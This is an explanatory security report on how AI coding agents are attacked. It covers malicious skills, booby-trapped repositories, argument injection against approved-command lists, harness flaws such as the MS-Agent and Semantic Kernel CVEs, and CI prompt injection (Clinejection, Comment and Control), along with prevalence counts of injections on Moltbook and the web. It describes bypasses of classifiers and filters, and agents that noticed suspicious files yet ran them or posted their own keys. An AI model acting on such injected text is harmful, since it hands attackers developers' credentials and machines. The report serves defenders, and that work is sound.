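The harmful part of a malicious skill is often in its written instructions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, labelled 632 vulnerabilities in malicious skills and found 84.2 percent of them in the main instruction file and only 8.5 percent in executable code. A conventional malware scanner that examines only the scripts would miss most of these vulnerabilities.

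Reviewers need to read a skill's instructions and scripts together. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script after each edit. The script uploads the presentation to a third party's server. The instruction looks like good practice, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so the theft becomes clear only when a reviewer traces the file from the instruction into the script.

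Four large studies searched the registries for malicious skills in 2026:

| Study | Skills examined | Method | Flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, from ClawHub and the 100 most used on skills.sh | Fixed rules and language-model judges, then manual review of some flagged skills | 534 with a critical issue | 76 |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January | Pattern matching and a language model, then sandbox runs and review by two researchers | 4,287 | 157 |
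| *MalSkills* (2026) | About 150,000, from seven registries | Rules combined with language-model reasoning, then manual review | 620 | 400 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157, from ClawHub, 20 April | Joint analysis of instructions and code, then test runs and manual review | 2,473 | 627 |

The confirmed counts shouldn't be added together, because several of the samples cover the same registry. They also depend heavily on a few publishers. Two accounts published 552 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues found. Without those accounts, the share of malicious skills in their sample falls from 0.95 percent to about 0.11 percent. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute 54.1 percent of their confirmed cases to one actor who used a template to impersonate brands.

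*MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that they reflect a few large campaigns and leave out most known techniques. A detector that does well on such a collection may have learned to recognise only one attacker's template. The benchmark therefore adds generated examples and reports results for the collected and generated skills separately.

Liu, Chen and colleagues probably undercounted malicious skills. They ran each of their 4,287 candidates in a container with decoy credentials for at most 60 seconds, and 762 showed at least one sign of trouble. They confirmed a skill as malicious only when two researchers independently agreed. In a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates, 1.9 percent were missed attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. If that sample is representative, the unconfirmed candidates contain roughly 78 more attacks, about half the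 number the study confirmed. Another 93.2 percent of the sample contained triggers that did not fire within the time limit, and the study doesn't establish what those would have done.

False alarms are common because legitimate skills do many of the same things as malicious ones. *MalSkills* wrongly flagged 220 skills, many of which installed software from a remote address or used a credential to contact an outside service. To tell whether such an installer is malicious, a reviewer often has to obtain and examine the program it downloads.

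Registries remove malicious skills. By 15 July, Zhao and colleagues could find only 23 of their 627 still on ClawHub, all labelled malicious or suspicious, and the registries in the January study removed all 157. But *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claim to run security checks, including ClawHub. Removing a skill from a registry also doesn't undo what it has already done to a host.

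After a single use, project-init, a ClawHub skill in *MalSkillBench*, makes every later agent session fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never calls on the skill again. It runs through the agent's own session startup, so a defender who checks only the operating system's startup programs and scheduled jobs would miss it. Two other skills, moltbookagent and publish-dist, rewrite the agent's description of itself. Snyk counts both among its 76 malicious skills but notes that moltbookagent takes no malicious action as such, so even confirmed cases depend partly on what a reviewer counts as malicious.

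A malicious skill gets installed when the registry's screening and the owner's review both miss it. On the host, the first sign is usually a download or a new process soon after the agent opens a recently installed skill. A reviewer should also look for instructions or code that the skill fetches at run time, because the attacker can change them after the review. Snyk found this kind of fetching in 2.9 percent of ClawHub skills and 21 percent of its malicious ones.

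### Ordinary work leads to it

An agent can run an attacker's code because the task seems to require it. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) demonstrated this in June for 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI systems. They asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to get a newly copied repository running.

The repository's setup instructions were to install some packages and then initialise the project. Claude Code installed the packages and tried to use the software, which stopped with an error message that the project had not been initialised. The message included a command to fix this, and Claude Code ran it. The command started a script that looked up a text record in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and executed its contents. The record contained a disguised command that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's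 machine that lets the attacker run commands on it.

The developer's terminal showed two lines saying that the platform was initialising and the environment was ready. Meanwhile, the attacker had a shell under the developer's account, with access to every key in its environment variables. Claude Code had approved a setup command but had never seen the text of the final command. Hall and Engelbrecht don't name the model or say how many attempts they made, so the demonstration doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

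The setup script is in the repository and plainly executes whatever the lookup returns, so a scanner can flag it without knowing the payload. The claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack because the payload isn't in the repository therefore goes too far. The harder problem, also seen in *MalSkills*, is that harmless installers download and run code too.

The host's process records would show the chain of processes from the agent to the setup script to a shell with an outside connection. An investigator who examines the repository will find the DNS lookup but not the command it returned. The attacker can edit the DNS record at any time, so the best evidence of what ran may be a DNS log that stored the answers as well as the queries. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the contents of any script and anything the script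 fetches. They report no patch, and coding agents still follow setup instructions in repositories as part of their normal work.

In its Friendly Fire demonstration, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, asked coding agents to perform security testing on a third-party library, a task that gave them good reason to be suspicious. The researchers used a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographic locations, to which they had added a few files.

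The documentation in the altered copy of geopy recommended a security-checking script. The script mentioned several well-known checking tools but also launched a malicious program, which came with decoy source code that made it look legitimate. Nothing in geopy's own code called these files. The agents found the script, judged it safe and ran it as part of the security review.

| Agent | Models | Approval setting |
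|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, four versions from 2.1.116 to 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Auto mode |
| Codex, version 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | Auto-review |

The check that failed in both settings was an AI classifier that decides which actions can go ahead without a person's approval. In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both models ran the program anyway. An alert based on the model's remarks might have caught these runs if it had stopped the agent before the next tool call.

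The institute developed the attack against Sonnet 4.6 and found that it worked on the other models without changes. It reports repeating the attack "numerous times, with success" but gives no success rate. The agent's task was to "perform security testing", which can reasonably be taken to include running test scripts, so the result may not hold for an agent told only to read the code.

More obvious instructions can fail. The institute mentions jqwik, a Java testing tool whose maintainer added text telling coding agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but some other agents did not. The Friendly Fire documentation contained only a recommendation, which would be unremarkable in a legitimate project.

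The institute informed Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither company's disclosure policy covers such attacks. The institute argues that the weakness can't be fixed in the model and advises against letting any agent read untrusted data while it can execute code. It also warns that sandboxes can have flaws too, but the demonstration did not include an attempt to escape from one. The test shows that an AI classifier's approval isn't enough to make it safe for these agents to test untrusted code on a machine that holds secrets. An automated build pipeline that uses an agent to review each software update could trigger the same attack with nobody watching.

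In a review task, the first clear sign of an attack is that the agent runs a program supplied by the code it is reviewing. A defender can detect this without analysing the program by recording which files came with the repository and alerting when the host executes one. In a setup task, running the repository's files is normal, so the defender has to alert on unexpected connections or attempts to read credentials instead.

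### An approved command does more than its approver supposed

Many agents have a list of commands they can run without asking a person. These are usually tools for searching files or reading a project's history, and approving each use would be tedious. In October 2025, *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed how attackers can exploit such lists through argument injection. The attacker supplies options that make an approved program do something unexpected. The firm demonstrated this against three popular agents, each with a single prompt.

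The first agent could run a project's tests without approval. The test command has an option to run the tests through another program, and the injected prompt set that option to a shell. The shell then downloaded and ran the attacker's script, even though neither the shell nor the download tool was on the approved list.

The second agent's developers had blocked some well-known dangerous options, but Trail of Bits found two approved tools whose options were unrestricted. It used one to write a file and the other to execute it. The attack needed both tools because the agent normally refused to create files without a person's approval.

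In the third agent, the model could not write commands and could only supply a search term, which the harness inserted into a search command. The attacker had the agent create a file and then search for a term formatted as a command-line option. The search program treated the term as an option and executed the file. The tool call would have looked like an ordinary search.

In the first two agents, the check failed because a rule approved a program without adequately checking its options. A person who permanently approves a search tool makes the same mistake. Trail of Bits considers lists of safe commands fundamentally flawed unless the agent also runs in a sandbox, because common tools have hundreds of options between them and blocking all the dangerous ones is impractical. The third agent's flaw is easier to fix, because most such programs accept a separator that marks everything after it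 as plain data, and the harness can put one before any text from the model.

The attack is hard to see in a log that records only program names, because every name in it is approved. In a log of full commands, the first sign is an option that names another program or an output file. Process records then show the approved tool starting another program. This is a strong sign of an attack when the tool is a file search, but a weak one when it is a test command, since test commands routinely start other programs.

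Trail of Bits typed its prompts directly to the agents but says the same text works when agents read it in code comments, repositories or log output. It didn't name the products because disclosure was still under way, so the article doesn't show whether their makers have fixed them. The article also cites earlier command-injection findings in Amazon Q, Claude Code and Cursor. To test for the same underlying design, operators can check whether their harness approves whole commands or only program names.

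### The harness fails

A harness can also contain an ordinary software flaw that lets text from the model become a command. MS-Agent, an agent framework from ModelScope, has a shell tool that checks each command against a list of forbidden patterns before running it. CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026) reports that attackers can get past the list by writing a command in a form the patterns don't cover (CVE-2026-2256).

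An indirect injection is enough to exploit the flaw. If the model passes on the injected command, the filter fails to block it and the shell runs it with the privileges of the MS-Agent process. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and had received neither a patch nor a statement when it published its note on 2 March. GCVE's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026) lists versions up to and including 1.6.0rc1 as affected and records a proof of concept.

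CERT/CC recommends replacing the list of forbidden patterns with a strict list of permitted commands. This would be an improvement, but Trail of Bits' results show that the new list would have to cover each command's options as well as its name. CERT/CC also advises operators to run such agents in a sandbox or with as few permissions as possible.

In May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents, that attackers could exploit even if an agent had no shell tool. Its researchers demonstrated the first, CVE-2026-26030, with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with the city's name. The framework inserted that name into Python code, which it ran to filter the hotel records. If an injected prompt made the model supply code instead of a city name, the framework could run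 that code too.

Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger and added a validator that rejected code containing forbidden names. The researchers bypassed it using names that weren't on its list, and opened the calculator program on the machine running the agent with a single prompt. The flaw affected agents that used the Python package before version 1.39.4 with its in-memory store and default search filter. The fix permits only a short list of safe operations.

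The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, let the model call a function that should have been unavailable to it. Semantic Kernel can run an agent's Python code in a cloud sandbox, and a helper function on the host copies files out of it. In the .NET version, a developer had accidentally marked this helper as a tool for the model. An injected prompt could therefore have the agent create a malicious script in the sandbox and copy it into the host's Startup folder, where Windows would run it the next time the user signed in. The sandbox worked as intended, but the exposed helper let the model move files from it to the host.

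Microsoft fixed this in .NET version 1.71.0 by removing the helper from the model's tools and checking the destination path when a developer's own code calls it. A related upload function, in both the Python and .NET versions, accepted any file path on the host, so an attacker could have used an injected prompt to copy SSH keys or other credentials into the sandbox. Microsoft added similar path checks for uploads, but developers have to turn them on.

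In the hotel case, the tool log shows a search, and the only early sign is a city name that contains code. A monitor that watches only the shell tool would miss it. Later, the agent's own process starts a command interpreter or a download program, which finding hotels doesn't require. In the file-copying case, the log shows a download to an unusual location, and the script may not run until much later. Microsoft provides queries for finding the suspicious child processes. It also advises operators to examine the whole period they ran a vulnerable version, because installing the update doesn't show whether someone had already exploited the flaw.

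Microsoft's June 2026 follow-up covers agents that browse untrusted web pages and can also contact privileged services on their own machine. A web page can reach these services through the agent, and some accept any request from the same computer on the assumption that outsiders can't send one. Microsoft concludes that local control services also need to authenticate and authorise requests.

### Opening a folder starts a program

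In the last class, the command comes from a settings file, and neither the model nor a command filter decides whether it runs. The file contains the command that starts a local MCP server, and many projects include such a file so that every developer gets the same tools. An attacker who writes the file chooses the command, and a coding agent may run it as soon as the developer opens the project's folder.

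The usual check is to ask users whether they trust the folder. This is weak because people often open an unfamiliar project to find out what it contains, and they have to answer before they have looked. The AI Now Institute, citing the security company Adversa, reports that Anthropic issued three patches in six months for attacks through repository configuration files. Those patches fixed particular flaws, but coding agents continue to read settings from repositories, so a user who agrees to trust a malicious folder may still start the attacker's program.

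The Miasma worm spread through other settings that work the same way. Antunovic's *Miasma Worm* reports that on 5 June 2026, attackers used a compromised contributor's account to add a malicious change to one of Microsoft's GitHub repositories. Within hours, GitHub had disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. Opening the repository in an AI coding tool was enough to trigger the worm, even if the developer didn't install a package.

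*Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes how this worked in one affected project. The attackers added an editor task, a saved command that a code editor can run on request, and set it to launch a disguised script whenever someone opened the folder. Copying the repository to a computer was harmless, but opening it in the VS Code editor or starting Claude Code in it ran the script automatically. The attackers also changed the project's test command to launch the same script, so an agent would have triggered it by running the tests.

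The attack begins when a program starts as the folder opens, before the harness has sent anything to the model, so the agent's transcript may be empty or look normal. This class is otherwise easier to investigate than 0DIN's attack, because the starting command is in a configuration file and the repository's history usually shows which account added it and when. A scanner can also read these files before anyone opens the folder and list every command they would start.

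### Failed checks and first signs

| Class | Check that fails | First observable event | Patched, or a design still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is persuaded | The model's judgement about whose instructions to follow | A shell command that downloads and runs a script, soon after the agent reads outside text | Design in use: OpenClaw runs shell commands without approval by default |
| The agent installs a malicious skill | The registry's screening and the owner's review | A download or new process soon after the agent opens a new skill | Registries removed most of the skills reported to them or later checked; skills can still run scripts with the user's rights |
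| Ordinary work leads to it | The agent's or a classifier's assessment of the command | In a review, the agent runs a file from the code under review; in a setup task, an install script makes an unexpected connection | Design in use; neither 0DIN nor AI Now reports a patch |
| An approved command does more than expected | A rule that approves programs without adequately checking their options | An approved command with an option that names another program or an output file | Status of the three unnamed products unknown; the design is easy to repeat |
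| The harness fails | A command filter, input validation or the choice of tools offered to the model | A tool call with code where data belongs, or a file copied to an odd location | Semantic Kernel patched in Python 1.39.4 and .NET 1.71.0; no MS-Agent patch as of 2 March 2026 |
| Opening a folder starts a program | The folder-trust prompt, where there is one | A new process as the folder opens, before the first call to the model | Anthropic patched specific flaws; settings supplied by repositories remain in use |

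## How an issue or pull request attacks a coding agent in a build pipeline

In a build pipeline, a stranger can start the agent by filing a bug report, whereas most of the attacks described so far require the victim to open a folder, install a skill or give the agent a task.

A build pipeline is a set of automated jobs that test, package and publish a project's code. GitHub Actions is GitHub's service for running these jobs. Maintainers describe each job in a workflow file, which lists the events that start the job, the steps it runs and the secrets it receives. When one of those events occurs, GitHub runs the steps on a temporary machine called a runner. On a public repository, anyone with an account can usually trigger some of these events by opening an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

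The runner may hold several credentials. GitHub gives each job a repository token, which may let the job post comments or change code. A job that uses an agent also needs a key for the model provider, and a release job needs credentials to publish new versions.

A coding agent chooses its steps after reading an issue, whereas a conventional pipeline job runs the same steps whatever the issue contains, unless the job inserts the issue's text into a command. Maintainers use agents for tedious work such as sorting bug reports and reviewing changes. They would save little time if someone had to approve every command, so the agent reads strangers' text unsupervised.

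By default, GitHub withholds secrets from a job triggered by a pull request from a fork, an outsider's copy of the repository. The security researcher Aonan Guan describes this safeguard in a post reproduced as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). Maintainers can override it, for example with the pull_request_target trigger. The safeguard also doesn't cover issues. A job triggered by a new issue runs from the project's main branch and receives the secrets referenced in its workflow file.

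### One attack, step by step

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose makers have announced 5 million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude read each new issue and wrote a first response. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone with a GitHub account could use this workflow to take over Cline's releases, and he described the attack in *Clinejection*.

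| Step | In Cline's repository | What the step depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted text | An issue title reports a tool error and tells the agent to install a helper package | A GitHub account |
| Trigger | The job starts for every new issue, whoever opened it | Workflow settings |
| Agent's reading | The workflow inserts the title directly into Claude's prompt | Workflow settings |
| Tool call | Claude runs the installation command | **The model has to be fooled**, and the workflow has to allow the shell |
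| Access to a secret | The package's install script reads the model key, then uses a shared cache to reach the job that holds the publishing tokens | Workflow settings |
| Way out | The attacker's code sends the secrets to an outside server | A runner with open network access |
| Later damage | The attacker publishes a malicious update, which many developers' machines install automatically | Tokens that cover the main product |

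In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 ran the installation in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many there were. GitHub lets people reach a fork's contents through the original repository's address, so the package's address began with the name of Cline's repository and would have looked familiar to someone reading the log. The install script ran as part of the command, so Claude could not inspect it first.

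Khan reproduced only this first stage. He inferred the rest from Cline's workflow files and a cache technique that had worked in his earlier disclosures. GitHub keeps a cache for each repository so that jobs don't download the same packages every time. Any workflow on the main branch can write to it, even one whose file never mentions caching. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the least recently used entries as soon as a repository exceeds its limit, normally 10 GB. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deletes the genuine entries, then store altered packages under the same names.

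Cline's nightly release job loaded packages from that cache at about 2 a.m. UTC. It also held the tokens for publishing test versions, which could publish the main product too. The two extension marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, while the npm registry ties it to the package, and Cline used the same npm package for both kinds of release.

The triage job had a restricted repository token, and its only other secret was the model key. A reviewer who looked only at that job could easily have judged it fairly safe.

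### What happened to Cline

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow the same day. Someone had probably already exploited the flaw by then. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly jobs had failed in an unusual way. The clean-up after the code download stopped without any output, which Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, his own publicly available tool for demonstrating cache attacks.

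On 10 February, Khan heard from an anonymous correspondent who said they had working publishing credentials for Cline. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the credentials and found no unauthorised releases. But it had deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only addition was an install script that put OpenClaw on the user's machine. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the version was available for roughly eight hours.

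The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, who considers the attack's overall impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its gateway. An attacker with the same token could have installed an infostealer instead.

Cline confirmed the unauthorised release, but the evidence that the thief got the token through an issue title is weaker. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* attributes the theft to an account named glthub-actions, with an "l" in place of the first "i", whose owner found Khan's proof of concept before he announced it. Khan calls the triage workflow only the most obvious route, and SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's disclosure, which is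 the date of the release. Cline had already removed the workflow by that date, so a thief who used it must have obtained the token before its removal.

Plate recommends trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts releases from a named workflow without a stored token, and advises maintainers to disable older tokens. These steps would have left no long-lived npm token to steal and use weeks later. They wouldn't alone stop an attacker whose code is already running inside the release workflow, so Khan also tells projects to keep shared caches out of release jobs.

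### Secrets that leave through GitHub

The attack on Cline needed an outside server to receive the stolen tokens. Guan's "Comment and Control" attacks, published on 15 April 2026, send the secrets out through GitHub itself. He demonstrated the first against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, then worked with Johns Hopkins University researchers to test the same idea on Google's and GitHub's agents.

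Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. It inserted the pull request's title into the prompt and started Claude with unrestricted tools and all of the job's environment variables. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to list the running processes and their environments. Claude did so, and the harness posted the result, including the Anthropic key and the repository token, as a security finding on the pull request. The same text went into the job's log, where Guan points out that few people would notice it.

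The attack on Google's Gemini CLI Action used an issue title and follow-up comments to get the agent to post its own Gemini key in a public comment.

An attack on GitHub's Copilot agent requires someone to assign the issue to the agent. Guan put the instructions in an HTML comment, which the agent receives but GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer would see an ordinary debugging request. Copilot filtered secrets from the shell's environment, scanned its commits for keys and restricted its network connections. Guan got four credentials past all three protections in a commit to GitHub, which the agent has to be able to reach.

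These were demonstrations, and Guan doesn't report how often each attack failed. They show that a defender who watches only for connections to unfamiliar servers would miss this type of theft, because the evidence is in the agent's comments, commits and logs. A search for key prefixes would find the Gemini key in the comment but miss a secret that the agent had encoded first.

Guan also objects to Anthropic's fix, which blocked the command he had used to list processes. Other programs can read the same information, so he recommends a list of permitted tools, as CERT/CC did for MS-Agent.

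### Approvals that no longer hold at the next stage

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in their makers' own repositories. He used the vendors' supplied configurations, so the results weren't caused by customer mistakes. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and locates the vulnerabilities in the harness. Two choices that are each reasonable alone can together expose a file. One component approves a command because it only reads the file, and another publishes the agent's output by default.

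Meged broke Claude Code's GitHub Action three times, each time after Anthropic had patched the previous flaw. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the first attack used argument injection, the second used read commands that needed no approval, and the third used public download counters on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The third attack did not connect to any server belonging to the attacker, and Meged says it left no logs.

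Gemini CLI's harness removed secrets from the environment of the process that ran the agent's commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process. The harness also ran commands without enforcing a restriction that the operator had configured on them. Google's advisory covers a further problem with folder trust. A harness on a developer's laptop can ask before it trusts a folder, but in a pipeline there is nobody to ask. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* explains that earlier versions, when they ran with no person present, automatically trusted the working folder and loaded configuration and environment variables from it.

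The Codex attack used AGENTS.md, a file that Codex, like OpenClaw, loads from its working folder as instructions. OpenAI's workflow for incoming issues ran Codex twice in the same folder. The first run read and classified the issue, and the second, which held a GitHub token, acted on the classification. A check between the two runs examined the first run's answer but not the files it had written. An issue containing a prompt injection could make the first run write the attacker's instructions into AGENTS.md, and the second run would then load them as trusted.

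Someone reviewing only the second pass would find no hostile text in the issue it handled, because the instructions came from the altered AGENTS.md in the folder. Comparing that file with the repository's committed version before each pass would reveal the change. GitHub normally deletes its own runners when a job ends, so in OpenAI's workflow the altered file would have influenced only the second pass. It could influence later runs if the job committed the file, saved the folder to a cache or ran on a permanent machine.

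Meged wants harnesses to check trust both when one component first approves something and again when another component uses it. That would address the Codex flaw, in which the second pass wrongly trusted a file that the first pass could write. It would have done less to protect Cline, whose maintainers had deliberately given shell access to an agent that read text from strangers.

### How the vendors responded

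CVSS, the usual severity scale for vulnerabilities, runs from 0 to 10. The table draws on the discoverers' accounts, Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*, and the advisory *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) in OSV.

| Product and case | Rating | Response | What it leaves to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, Clinejection | Endor Labs judged the impact of version 2.3.0 low | Removed the triage workflow, took caches out of release jobs and, after the error, revoked the right token | Cline first said that users needed to do nothing; version 2.4.0 replaced the unauthorised release |
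| Claude Code Security Review, Comment and Control | CVSS 9.4 | Blocked one command, added security guidance and paid $100 | Anthropic says the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" |
| Gemini CLI Action, Comment and Control | None reported | Accepted the report and paid $1,337 | Limiting the agent's tools and secrets |
| GitHub Copilot agent, Comment and Control | None reported | Closed the report, reopened it after Guan's objection and paid $500 | GitHub calls the exposure a known architectural limitation and is exploring further restrictions |
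| Claude Code, Black Hat | CVE-2026-54316 | Several patches, with a bounty in each round | Checking which actions the product approves by default |
| Gemini CLI, Black Hat | CVSS 10.0 | Changed folder trust and tool permissions; advisory published 24 April 2026 | Existing workflows may need changes, because the update can break them |
| Codex, Black Hat | None reported | Split its own workflow into isolated jobs | OpenAI documents AGENTS.md as untrusted input, so users have to protect it in their own workflows |

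The bounties are a poor guide to severity, since Anthropic paid $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4. Meged adds that paying for each bypass separately can lead a vendor to treat the problem as closed while the underlying exposure remains.

Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the Black Hat flaws. But OpenAI's change to its own repository doesn't protect companies that have built similar two-pass workflows, which Underhill warns may still be vulnerable. Anthropic's position on its review tool also leaves the main decision to the maintainer. If the vendor doesn't claim that the tool withstands injection, it is unsafe to run it on strangers' pull requests with access to valuable secrets, even when the software is fully up to date.

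### Reading a workflow file

A reviewer can find much of this exposure without running anything. The table applies four questions to Cline's triage workflow.

| Question | Where to look | Cline's answer | Safer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it? | The list of events, and any setting that admits people without write access | Anyone who opened an issue | People who can already change the code |
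| Which secrets does the job receive? | Named secrets, environment variables and the repository token's permissions | The model key and a restricted repository token | Only what the task requires, and never a publishing credential |
| What may the agent run? | The list of allowed tools; a missing list may mean no limit | The shell, file reading and writing, and web access | File reading and the few GitHub commands that triage needs |
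| Where does its output go? | Comments, logs, commits, caches and any files that a later job loads | Among other places, a cache that the release job also used | Separate folders for each job, and no shared cache for releases |

The fourth question takes the most work, because the answer may be in another file. In Cline's case, the reviewer had to open the nightly release workflow to see that it used the same cache, then check the registries' rules to learn what its tokens could publish. Meged advises teams to trace everything the agent can influence to the later stage that uses it with different privileges.

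One setting can also weaken another. An agent whose tool list permits file reading and forbids the shell can still publish a key if it can read the runner's environment and its replies are public. Limiting the secrets in the job reduces what the agent can leak, even when the tool list has a gap.

Copilot starts when someone assigns it an issue, so the workflow file doesn't determine who can start it. Before assigning it a stranger's issue, the maintainer should read the issue's raw text, where hidden comments are visible.

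The workflow file also doesn't show the harness's built-in approvals. Meged, quoted by Witts, advises users to "read the defaults, not the documentation". That means checking which commands and websites the installed version allows without approval, which folders it trusts when no person is present, and which files it loads as instructions. An update can change any of these without a change to the workflow file.

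## Estimating how often attacks arrive and how often they succeed

LayerX, 0DIN and the AI Now Institute each showed that an attack on an agent can work, but none published a success rate. A defender deciding how much to spend on detection needs to know how often hostile text reaches an agent (exposure), how often an agent that reads the text follows its instructions (compliance), and how often that leads to harm, such as a deleted file or the use of a stolen key (damage).

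A high figure for one is only weak evidence that the others are high. A malicious post is harmless if no agent reads it, and an agent that tries to send a key over a blocked connection has complied, but the attacker gains nothing. Most published figures cover only one of the three.

### Two counts of hostile posts on Moltbook

Moltbook is a convenient place to measure exposure because its posts are public and agents are meant to read them. For *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs collected 228,684 posts from more than 39,500 accounts, published between 28 January and 13 February 2026. A language model filtered out the benign posts, then sorted the rest into three classes. Posts that fitted more than one class went into the most serious one.

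| Class | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 186,891 | 81.72% |
| Toxic: harassment, insults, hate speech | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Manipulative: flattery, appeals to fear, demands for obedience | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Malicious: scams, malware, credential theft, destructive commands | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, but no class assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

The study's headline figure, 18.28 percent, is the share of posts that the model did not classify as benign. It greatly overstates how often agents encountered attacks on their keys or host, because seven in ten of those posts were classified as manipulative. Experts who reviewed about 400 posts from all four classes disagreed with the model mostly about the manipulative ones, and 10a Labs warns that this class may be too broad. One person may also account for a large part of the total, because the two accounts that flooded Moltbook on 31 January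 produced 7,179 posts, equal to about 17 percent of the number of posts in the harmful classes.

The malicious class is more relevant to these attacks, and a cybersecurity expert checked the posts the model assigned to it, but many of them are ordinary scams. The largest group of posts promoted trading signals, and the second largest predicted the collapse of civilisation. Each group came from two accounts. 10a Labs gives no separate count for credential theft or host execution.

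The 1.48 percent is an upper limit for those two attacks only if the model missed very few malicious posts. The model labeled 55 posts benign for every one it labeled malicious, so if 1 percent of the benign labels were wrong, the number of malicious posts would rise by more than half. A review of 400 posts spread over all the classes is too small to rule that out.

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) counted more attacks in less time, with 15,915 in the nine days to 5 February. It puts this at about 4 percent of all content, although its totals of 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments give 3.3 percent. The daily rate also settled at 4 percent after peaking at 20 percent on the second day, which may explain the difference.

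Their count is higher than 10a Labs' partly because it includes comments and uses a different definition of an attack. They searched for seven types of text pattern, including anti-human rhetoric. A type they call API injection made up 61.5 percent of the matches, and social engineering, which includes essays urging agents to break free of human control, made up 31.9 percent. Only 3.7 percent of the matches were prompt injection, or about one in 800 of all the items searched. Even that type is broad, since their example is a post with working code that exploits a flaw in Moltbook's voting system. A scam in plain English might match none of their patterns, but 10a Labs would class it as malicious. The two percentages measure different things, so the true rate of credential and host attacks may not lie between them.

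Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored six times as high as normal posts on average, and conclude that the platform amplifies attacks. If agents mostly read high-scoring posts, they would see more attacks than the share of hostile posts suggests. But four posts earned more than half of the attack posts' points. The highest score was 730,718, and the researchers counted only 27,269 agents on the platform, so the score can't represent one vote per agent. Comments are a better guide to attention, and attack posts received about twice as many as other posts.

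### Injections on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses and returned 27,860 matches, which they validated by labelling similar cases in groups. Fewer than half were genuine, because tutorials, documentation and news articles quote the same phrases. The study confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million.

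Few of these injections were meant to obtain credentials or run commands. The analysis of their purposes also included 3,312 examples from two services that scan internet-connected machines. Of the combined 15,387 injections, 8,469 were instructions to produce garbage, such as random numbers. There were 4,093 meant to protect personal data or copyrighted text, and 3,096 meant to expose AI visitors. Only 157 contained commands, for example to delete files or a database table, and 4 were requests for secrets, together about 1 percent of the total.

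In Common Crawl, site operators had placed four in five of the injections themselves. Many were in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but browsers don't display. An operator who tells scrapers to output random numbers is probably trying to keep them away.

The search could find only injections with familiar wording, mostly in English, and Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login. A site can also show an injection only to visitors it identifies as agents, and the archive would then hold a copy without the injection. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower limits.

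Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl by a similar method, and Gemini classified the matches before people reviewed them. Google found a small number of attempts to steal data, one of which was a website author's own experiment, and several sites with commands that would delete the user's files. It judged most of them crude and unlikely to succeed. Malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

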